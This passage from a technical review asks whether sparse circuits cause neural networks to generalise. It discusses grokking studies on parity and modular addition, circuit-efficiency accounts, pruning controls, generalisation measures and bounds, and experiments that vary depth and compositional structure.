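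Even if sparsity predicts better generalisation or appears before it, a common cause could explain both. Weight decay, for example, could both switch off neurons and improve test accuracy. Experiments that increase sparsity directly have side effects, because pruning usually comes with extra training and a sparsity penalty also shrinks the remaining weights. These experiments therefore need a control with the same side effects but no added sparsity.

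### Grokking on a parity task

In grokking, a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones, which makes it useful for studying timing. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons to compute the parity of three bits out of forty. The networks received all forty bits and had to learn from 1,000 examples which three mattered. Training accuracy reached 100% early, but test accuracy stayed near chance before suddenly jumping to 100%.

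The study measured sparsity by removing neurons in order, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, to find the smallest network that still gave the full network's answer on every input. This smallest network shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped, ending with 6 neurons in three runs and 8 in the other two. The weights of these neurons began to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while those of most other neurons shrank. The timing fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that sparsity came first or caused the jump.

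The small networks may not be compositional. A lookup table for three bits needs eight neurons, one for each pattern, and Merrill and colleagues constructed a variant with six. They suggest that their networks learned something similar. If so, the circuit works on new inputs because it ignores the other 37 bits, not because it combines simple steps. They also describe a four-neuron solution that uses the sum of the three bits, but training never produced it.

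Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsity to weight decay, but the way individual neurons grow during training must also matter. As the section on pathways showed, a network can spread a signal over more neurons without increasing the sum of squared weights, so weight decay alone doesn't favour 6 neurons over 60.

### A circuit with few frequencies and many neurons

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

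The network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding *b* means turning by an angle proportional to *b*. Its input weights represent each number by the sine and cosine of its angle. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*. The output weights then score each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *a* + *b* and *c*, which is largest when they match.

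A frequency is the number of times the 113 numbers wrap around the circle. With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If these have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.6. Removing these five frequencies from the network's output reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

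So the circuit is sparse in frequencies but not in neurons. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 each closely followed just one of the five frequencies. Counting neurons, as Merrill and colleagues did, would probably make this network look dense. The network is better evidence of composition than the parity networks, because the intermediate sines and cosines for *a* + *b* can be read from its neurons.

Nanda and colleagues followed the circuit through training. The network memorised its training examples during the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed performance on those examples, so the network was already coming to rely on the circuit, although test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. The Gini coefficient across frequencies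 rose sharply only in this period.

The generalising circuit therefore formed long before the network became sparse by this measure. Sparsity rose when the competing solution disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This makes them more useful for explaining a jump in accuracy than for predicting one.

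### Why an efficient circuit need not be sparse

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the jump as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores from small weights. Training finds the memorising circuit faster, but weight decay favours the generalising one if it is more efficient. Rohin Shah had earlier suggested something similar in the comments on Pope's post.

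The account also predicts when this should fail. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, while a generalising circuit doesn't. Suppose the squared weights add up to 20 in a generalising circuit and to 0.01 per example in a memorising one. The memorising circuit then has the smaller total only when there are fewer than 2,000 examples.

Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had learned modular addition from the full dataset and continuing to train them on part of it. Below a critical number of examples, test accuracy fell to near zero, which they called ungrokking. The critical number was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. They also trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical number. At least six of these networks ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%, long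 after fitting the training data. The account had predicted both results, and because the predictions were surprising and specific, it is more convincing than one fitted to known results.

But an efficient circuit isn't necessarily sparse. It can use most of a layer's neurons, because spreading a signal across them doesn't have to increase the sum of squared weights. These experiments also varied the amount of data, so they don't test the effect of making a circuit sparser.

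The account relies on weight decay, but several studies have found grokking without it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks' weights kept growing as the networks generalised on modular arithmetic. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists similar results for modular addition and for MNIST digits. Varma and colleagues knew of earlier cases and suggested that gradient descent might favour efficient circuits in some other way. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) instead emphasises how large each update is relative to the weights. Shrinking the weights raises this ratio, but so does a higher learning rate.

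### Does making a network sparser help?

Two studies by other groups found that neurons switched off around the time of grokking. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), the share of inactive neurons fell while the network memorised and then rose, and this turning point came earlier with stronger weight decay. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) also found that later layers were sparser. A comparison run with no weight decay and standard starting weights showed neither the sparsity nor the grokking, but either of those two changes could affect generalisation without acting through sparsity.

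A sparsity penalty is a more direct intervention. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network on addition modulo 97, replacing weight decay with either an L1 penalty or a penalty that favours low rank. Both penalties produced grokking. In their theory, the delay before the network generalises is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength), so halving the penalty strength at a fixed learning rate doubles the delay.

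A sparsity penalty helps when the function to be learned is sparse. Suppose a linear model has one training example, with inputs 2 and 1 and output 2. Among the weights that fit this example, the L1 penalty gives 1 and 0, which have the smallest sum of absolute values, and weight decay gives 0.8 and 0.4, which have the smallest sum of squares. If the true weights are 1 and 0, the L1 solution correctly predicts 0 for the new inputs 0 and 1, while the weight-decay solution predicts 0.4. If the true weights are 0.8 and 0.4, the L1 solution is wrong.

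Notsawo and colleagues also found that deep linear networks could recover sparse solutions without any explicit penalty, while shallow ones couldn't. This closely resembles the full hypothesis, since depth led to sparsity and sparsity led to generalisation. But the sparsity was in the coefficients of a linear function, and they chose tasks with sparse solutions, so the result isn't evidence that depth produces sparse circuits in nonlinear networks.

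Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested whether low rank causes grokking. Low rank is different from few paths, but their study is a good model for testing sparsity. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. All the networks memorised their training examples within 250 steps, but those that grokked took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The rank of the weights into the MLP fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whenever that happened. The effective rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked, compared with 15–23% in those that only memorised.

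They then limited the rank from the start. Writing a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices limits its rank, but using a product also changes how the network learns, even when the two matrices are large enough to allow full rank. The control therefore used the same kind of product with no limit on rank. Compared with this control, limiting the rank of the MLP's input weights never made grokking happen earlier on average. Limiting the rank of the input embedding (the table of numbers representing each input) prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. A comparison with the ordinary network would have wrongly suggested that low rank speeds up grokking.

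Surprisingly, a low-rank penalty produced grokking in one study, but low-rank limits didn't speed it up in the other. This may be because the penalty in the first study replaced weight decay, while the transformers in the second already had strong weight decay. A network may need some regularisation of this kind to move away from a memorised solution. A useful next experiment would be to add sparsity to networks that already have enough regularisation, with a control for the side effects of adding it.

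### Grokking in deeper networks

Most of the grokking networks described so far have one hidden layer or one transformer layer, so they provide little evidence about the effect of depth. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained deeper networks on addition modulo 97 and report that four-layer networks consistently failed to grok. Another experiment in the same paper contradicts this. The table shows how many of five runs reached 99% test accuracy with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU.

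| Layers | Width | Residual connections and normalisation | Weight decay | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | no | 0.002 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 256 | no | 0.002 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 | 512 | no | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 512 | yes | 0.002 | 3 of 5 |

The successful four-layer networks were wider, had less weight decay and used a higher learning rate than those that failed. Manir and Rupa give two conflicting explanations for the failures. In the section on depth, they suggest the networks were stuck in a memorised solution, but in the section on activation functions, they suggest weight decay stopped the same networks from memorising at all. The second is more likely, since they list no step at which these networks fitted the training data. The eight-layer networks differ in too many ways for a comparison. None of these experiments measured circuits.

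### Why pruning sometimes improves test accuracy

Pruning is an obvious way to vary sparsity, and moderate pruning followed by retraining often improves test accuracy slightly. Frankle and Carbin's lottery tickets, for example, could learn faster than the full network and reach higher test accuracy. Heavier pruning lowers accuracy.

Pruning may improve generalisation through two side effects rather than through sparsity itself. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) found that repeated pruning and retraining gives the network more training, which at some densities lowers its training loss below the dense network's. At other densities, removing weights acts as regularisation and reduces the harm from mislabelled training examples. Both effects were needed to explain their results, and the smaller size alone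 was not enough.

A network that trains for 20 epochs, then for another 20 after each of five pruning rounds, trains for 120 epochs in total. A fair comparison is a dense network trained for 120 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule. Lottery tickets are slightly different because their weights go back to early values after each round, so the extra training affects only which weights survive.

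A second control is a narrower dense network with the same number of weights as the sparse one. If it generalises equally well, the advantage comes from having fewer weights, not from arranging them sparsely. To test whether the particular connections matter, one can train a network with the same density in each layer but randomly chosen connections.

### Predicting test error across many networks

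*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) is one of the largest comparisons of ways to predict generalisation. It tested over 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional image classifiers trained with different settings. All the networks reached the same low training loss, so differences in fit couldn't explain the differences in test error. The path norm was a reasonable predictor, but some other measures based on the size of the weights tended to predict better generalisation for networks that generalised worse. Measures of sharpness were among the best predictors.

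*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that averaging over many networks can hide cases where a measure fails to predict generalisation. For example, a measure might rank networks correctly when the learning rate changes but in reverse when the width changes. A measure used to support a claim about depth therefore has to work when depth is the only setting that varies.

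A low path norm is also not evidence of few important paths. Suppose one network has a single path with a strength of 1, and another has 100 paths with a strength of 0.01 each. The absolute strengths add up to 1 in both. Jiang and colleagues used a version based on squared weights. The squared strengths add up to 1 in the first network and 0.01 in the second, so the network that spreads its signal over more paths looks simpler by this measure. If a low value predicts good generalisation, that could equally be evidence for or against the concentration claim.

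The effective number of paths distinguishes these cases because it depends on how the total is divided among the paths, not on the total's size. The two passes described in the last section compute it exactly for small ReLU networks. A useful test would be to calculate it for networks with the same training loss and check whether it predicts test error better than the path norm does.

### Bounds for sparse networks and sparse functions

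A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. It usually depends on the number of training examples and a measure of the network's complexity. Some bounds use sparsity to get a tighter limit, but that sparsity may be in the function the network has to learn rather than in the network itself.

*Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (Galanti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds for sparse networks, in which each neuron has only a few inputs, as in convolutional networks. Suppose a filter with a norm of 1 is applied at 1,000 positions in an image. Written as one large matrix, this layer has a norm of about 32, and the product of the norms of five such layers is about 30 million. The paper's bounds use the norm of the filter instead, so the product stays at 1. The bounds include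 other factors, but can still be orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones.

Danhofer and colleagues describe a related result by Xu and colleagues (2023), and stress that the improvement comes from the sparse weight matrices, not from using the same filter everywhere. The bounds help explain why convolutional networks generalise, but in both cases the designer chose the sparse connections, so the bounds don't show that a fully connected network would learn similar ones.

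Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, assume that the function to be learned, rather than the network, is sparse, meaning that it is composed of smaller functions with few inputs. They limit the product of the layers' weight norms, *K*, but not the number of weights. For a function of eight inputs with a limited slope, their theorem guarantees half the error, ignoring constants, if *K* grows 2³⁷-fold. If the function is a binary tree of two-input functions, 2¹⁸-fold growth is enough. With 64 inputs, the factors are 2⁴⁸¹ and 2³⁶. The number of training examples needed depends on how many inputs the small functions have rather than on the total number of inputs.

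These results support the view that compositional structure makes a task easier to learn, but they don't require the trained network to be sparse. The theorem allows networks of any width above a minimum, and a dense network with small enough weights would also satisfy the norm limit. The proof constructs one suitable network and doesn't show that training would find it. The proof also uses relatively few, wide layers, because the guarantee weakens as depth increases.

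### Experiments that vary composition and depth

*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) uses artificial data to measure how compositional structure affects the number of examples a network needs. In its sparse random hierarchy model, a class label expands into a few high-level features, each of those expands into a few lower-level ones, and so on. Every feature has several interchangeable expansions, called synonyms. Blank positions surround the informative features, so these can shift slightly without changing the label, just as the lines in a sketch of a dog can move a little and still show a dog.

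Ignoring constants, a convolutional network needed (*b* + 1)² × *n* × *m*^*L* examples, while a network with the same local connections but separate weights at each position needed *s*^(*L*/2) × (*b* + 1)^*L* × *n* × *m*^*L*. Here *L* is the number of levels, *s* the number of features in each expansion, *m* the number of synonyms, *b* the number of blanks per feature and *n* the number of classes.

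For this second type of network, Tomasini and Wyart conclude that sparser data are easier to learn when the input size is fixed. For example, with 64 positions, ten classes, ten synonyms, two features per expansion and one blank per feature, the data have three levels and the network needs about 226,000 examples. With three blanks per feature, the data have two levels and the network needs about 32,000. But if the number of levels stays at three, going from one blank to three multiplies the number of examples needed by eight. The extra blanks therefore help only because they reduce the number of levels when the input size is fixed.

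The experiments give good evidence of a link between composition and generalisation. Networks learned to ignore synonym swaps and small shifts with the same number of examples they needed to learn the task. In the version without blanks, earlier work found that shallow networks needed exponentially many examples as the input grew, while deep ones needed only polynomially many. But the sparsity here is in the data, and measuring how the output changes after a swap doesn't show how many neurons or paths the network uses. The main experiments also matched the number of hidden layers to the number of levels in the data, so they didn't vary network depth on its own.

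In *The Impact of Depth and Width on Transformer Language Model Generalization*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) compared transformers of different depths, making deeper ones narrower to keep the number of parameters at 41, 134 or 374 million. They then tested how well the models handled new combinations of familiar elements. Deeper models did better, but the benefit of extra layers shrank quickly. Better language modelling explained only part of the deeper models' advantage.

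This is some of the best evidence that depth itself helps with composition. Danhofer and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that transformers develop compositional structure across their layers, but the experiments tested the models' answers and didn't examine their circuits. Finding circuits in these models, or in new ones trained the same way, would show whether the deeper ones use longer chains of steps, fewer units, or neither.

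### Sparse networks that fail and dense networks that work

Sparse circuits can also make generalisation worse. Suppose the training examples in the parity task contained a mistake, so that one of the other 37 bits always matched the correct answer. A network could then fit the data with only two ReLU neurons, one active when this bit is +1 and the other when it is −1. This circuit would be much sparser than the real solution, which uses six or eight neurons, but it would perform at chance on new inputs without the mistake. Many of the pruned pronoun circuits in the section on circuit discovery had a similar problem.

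Sparsity doesn't guarantee generalisation, even when the training data are correct. In Prakash and Martin (2026), *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, a three-layer network trained on some of the MNIST digits without weight decay first grokked, then lost much of its test accuracy after about a million training steps, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. They describe the collapse as a return to chance, but test accuracy fell only to about 50%, and guessing would give 10%. The sparsity of the network's activity tracked the earlier rise in test accuracy but did not reveal the collapse. Prakash and Martin were promoting a different measure, from a tool Martin helped develop, so an independent test would be useful.

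Networks can also generalise without becoming sparse. Mehendale and Chopra trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons on modular addition, using squared error. It reached 100% test accuracy, but keeping its outputs within 10% of their original values still required 122 to 127 of the 128 directions in its first layer. At one checkpoint, 65 directions preserved nearly all of its accuracy. The gap between the correct outputs and the wrong ones had grown, so large errors in the outputs no longer changed the answers.

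The parity study's count of active neurons may have the same weakness, because it was also based only on the network's answers. Some of the drop to six or eight neurons could come from the network becoming more confident. Repeating the count with a limit on how much the output itself can change would show how much of the drop remains.
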